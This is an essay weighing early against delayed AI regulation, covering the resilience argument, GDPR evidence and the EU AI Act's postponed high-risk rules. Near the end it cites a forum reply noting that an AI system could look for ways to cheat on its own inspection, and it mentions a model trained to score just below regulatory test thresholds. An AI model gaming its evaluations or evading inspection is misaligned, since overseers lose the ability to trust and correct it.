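Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society has more time to respond to AI than headlines suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene, so society may change gradually even if AI's abilities jump suddenly.

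This argument doesn't cover criminals, who can use a new ability without reorganizing a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor address misuse separately in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a dangerous model gains a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. Nuclear controls work better because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

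Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and take computer security as their model. Automated tools that anyone can download have been finding software flaws faster than any human for years. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. They concede that the transition was rough, with teenagers at one point knocking large shopping sites offline.

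They support quite a few early measures. They say governments should pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also favor transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and they accept testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare. Most of these measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

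Resilience shifts the cost of protection from AI companies to others. A hospital, for example, would spend its own money, or taxpayers' money, to protect itself from products that other people sell. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the US government is bad at building resilience, which would require many agencies to cooperate for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this view in one respect, because it came mostly from an unreleased model, so slow adoption offered no protection. But Hugging Face's own defenses stopped the attack, which counts in their favor.

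### Watching closely and choosing the target

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a British engineer who blogs as "prof serious" (2026) worries that early rules can create a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions, and the restrictions stop the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. This is a real danger if people learn about harms mainly through use, as Gans's model assumes.

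The essay proposes an observatory with enough technical experts to see how people are using AI and detect harm as it emerges. It would collect reports of incidents and near misses, and pass its findings to bodies that could quickly restrict a use or require changes to a system. Those bodies could act on tests and near misses, before anyone had suffered harm. The observatory would need companies to report incidents, as California's SB 53 requires, and a regulator with emergency powers, which the SAFE AI Act would create. So watching closely and acting fast may require much of the legislation that supporters of early action want.

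Leicht objects only to comprehensive rules. In July 2025, he wrote that he didn't know whether the law should regulate models, finished products or companies, because the answer depended on which technical approach won. He thought rules that suit any approach, such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, were worthwhile but too limited for the problem. Rules that take effect only when AI reaches a certain score on a test would need better tests, he argued, because companies could train a model to score just below it, and politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

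Leicht would still act early on transparency, government expertise and society's resilience, and he opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws because governments might have to move quickly. He also concedes the main point against waiting, which is that by the time people are sure a new kind of AI needs a law, it may be too late to pass one.

### Do rules become entrenched too?

According to prof serious, engineers may build a rule into their systems so thoroughly that repealing the rule is easier than removing its effects. The essay gives no example, but encryption is one. In the 1990s the US government limited how strong exported encryption could be, so engineers added a deliberately weak mode to web software. The government had dropped most of the limits by 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many secure websites into the weak mode, because nobody had removed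 it.

Critics of early regulation more often cite the British "Red Flag" laws. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) describes how these laws kept early motor cars to walking pace by requiring a man with a red flag to walk ahead of them. It argues that regulators were guarding against a danger they knew from runaway horses, and so gave the public a false sense of security about cars.

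Parliament actually passed the flag rule in 1865 for heavy steam engines that hauled loads on ordinary roads, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his first car. The person with the flag had to walk at least 60 yards ahead and help with frightened horses, and the speed limit was four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles from this requirement and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

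Legislators wrote a reasonable rule for one machine, and it later applied to another they had not imagined. The rule may have discouraged British inventors from building light road vehicles while the French and Germans went ahead with them. But very few gasoline cars had reached Britain before 1895, so Parliament changed the law soon after there was much demand to change it. The flag requirement also did nothing about smog or dependence on oil, which supports the critics' claim that early rules tend to address familiar dangers.

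### What happened to apps after Europe's privacy law

The effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, are easier to measure. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps halved in the following months.

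Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third of them is less serious than the halving of new apps. Developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never launched would have been hits. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the value people get from apps by about a third.

The study mostly compares the same store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 could explain part of the drop. It also does not measure the value of privacy, and some of the apps that disappeared may have been the ones that misused people's data. App stores were ten years old by then, so the study measures the harm from a broad rule rather than from acting early.

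Another study tests the claim that rules protect large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. But the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, so at least this effect of the law did not become entrenched.

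### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and border control. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, although France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules late in the talks. The final law was published in July 2024. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose chapter that August. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026.

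Companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply with the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that businesses were worried about having to comply without enough standards or guidance.

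In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The EU adopted the amendments in June 2026, and they were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2028, a delay of one year.

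The first draft had no chapter on the models that now worry people most, which supports Leicht's view that legislators were trying to regulate a technology that kept changing. But they added that chapter before the law passed. It has applied since August 2025, whereas much of the original core still doesn't apply.

The postponement isn't much of a correction in Collingridge's sense, because the high-risk rules had never applied and nobody had learned from using them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU only gained time. By contrast, the amendments also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of the social network X had produced many such images with xAI's chatbot Grok around the start of 2026, and the ban took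 effect that December. Legislators were able to respond to this visible harm within a year partly because they already had a law to amend.

Industry pressure and the lack of standards probably both contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules, and their effects are hard to separate. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the need for standards as the official reason. The Council also stresses competitiveness in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission had proposed starting the rules earlier if the standards were ready, but the Parliament and Council chose fixed dates. If the standards are ready in time and politicians postpone the rules again, industry pressure will be the better explanation.

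The AI Act will have taken seven years to go from proposal to full effect. That is a good reason not to put too much technical detail into an early law, but also a reason to doubt that a government starting from nothing could respond quickly to a new danger.

### What a quick response would need

An official who plans to respond to harm needs the power to act, access to information and expert staff before the harm appears. The US Surgeon General had none of the necessary powers over leaded gasoline in 1925. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes building government capacity now while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. Thierer and Leicht would accept something close to this, so it may be the easiest early step to agree on.

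A slow response does more damage when the harm grows quickly. Suppose a government takes five months to notice a harmful use of AI and stop it. If the harm doubles every year, it will be about a third larger by then, but if it doubles every month, it will be 32 times as large.

Some harms also can't be reversed, however fast the response. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or bring back people who die in an epidemic. The draft California report that the Internet Governance Project criticizes warned that waiting for stronger evidence might make it impossible to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a DNA company can refuse a dangerous order even if the idea for it came from a model that has already spread everywhere. That is a good reason to screen orders, but screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it.

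The evidence on whether AI is spreading slowly is mixed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after it reached 100 million users in its first two months, since it had only 200 million a year later. Growth then picked up, and AI tools now have more than a billion users.

But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people rely on AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models came out, less than 1% of its users tried them on a given day. In August 2025 a national survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults used generative AI, but that it was involved in less than 6% of working hours. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5%. AI has reached people very quickly, but its measured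 effect on the economy has been much slower. Neither fact shows how soon a particular hospital or software company will be unable to manage without it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI would differ from earlier technologies even if its effects were gradual. Electricity also spread slowly, but an AI system, unlike a power station, can look for ways to cheat on its own inspection.

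### Where the two camps disagree

Much of the argument comes down to facts that people could check, at least in principle.

| Question | People who would wait | People who would act early |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will society depend on AI? | Over decades | Within a few years, in some sectors |
| Will small incidents come before large ones? | Usually | Perhaps not, because a new model may be dangerous on arrival |
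| Does AI help defenders as much as attackers? | Yes, if they invest in defense | Not for every threat, especially biological ones |
| Can people undo the harm? | Mostly | Sometimes not |
| Which is harder to reverse? | A mistaken rule | A technology that people rely on |

*Individual writers don't always fit one column. Leicht, for example, would wait to pass comprehensive rules but thinks a new model could be dangerous almost at once.*

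The last question probably has no general answer. The weak encryption mode outlasted its rule by fifteen years, but Colorado replaced its AI law before the law took effect. The answer may depend on whether anyone has built something that relies on the rule, and on whether the people who want the rule removed are better organized than the people it protects.
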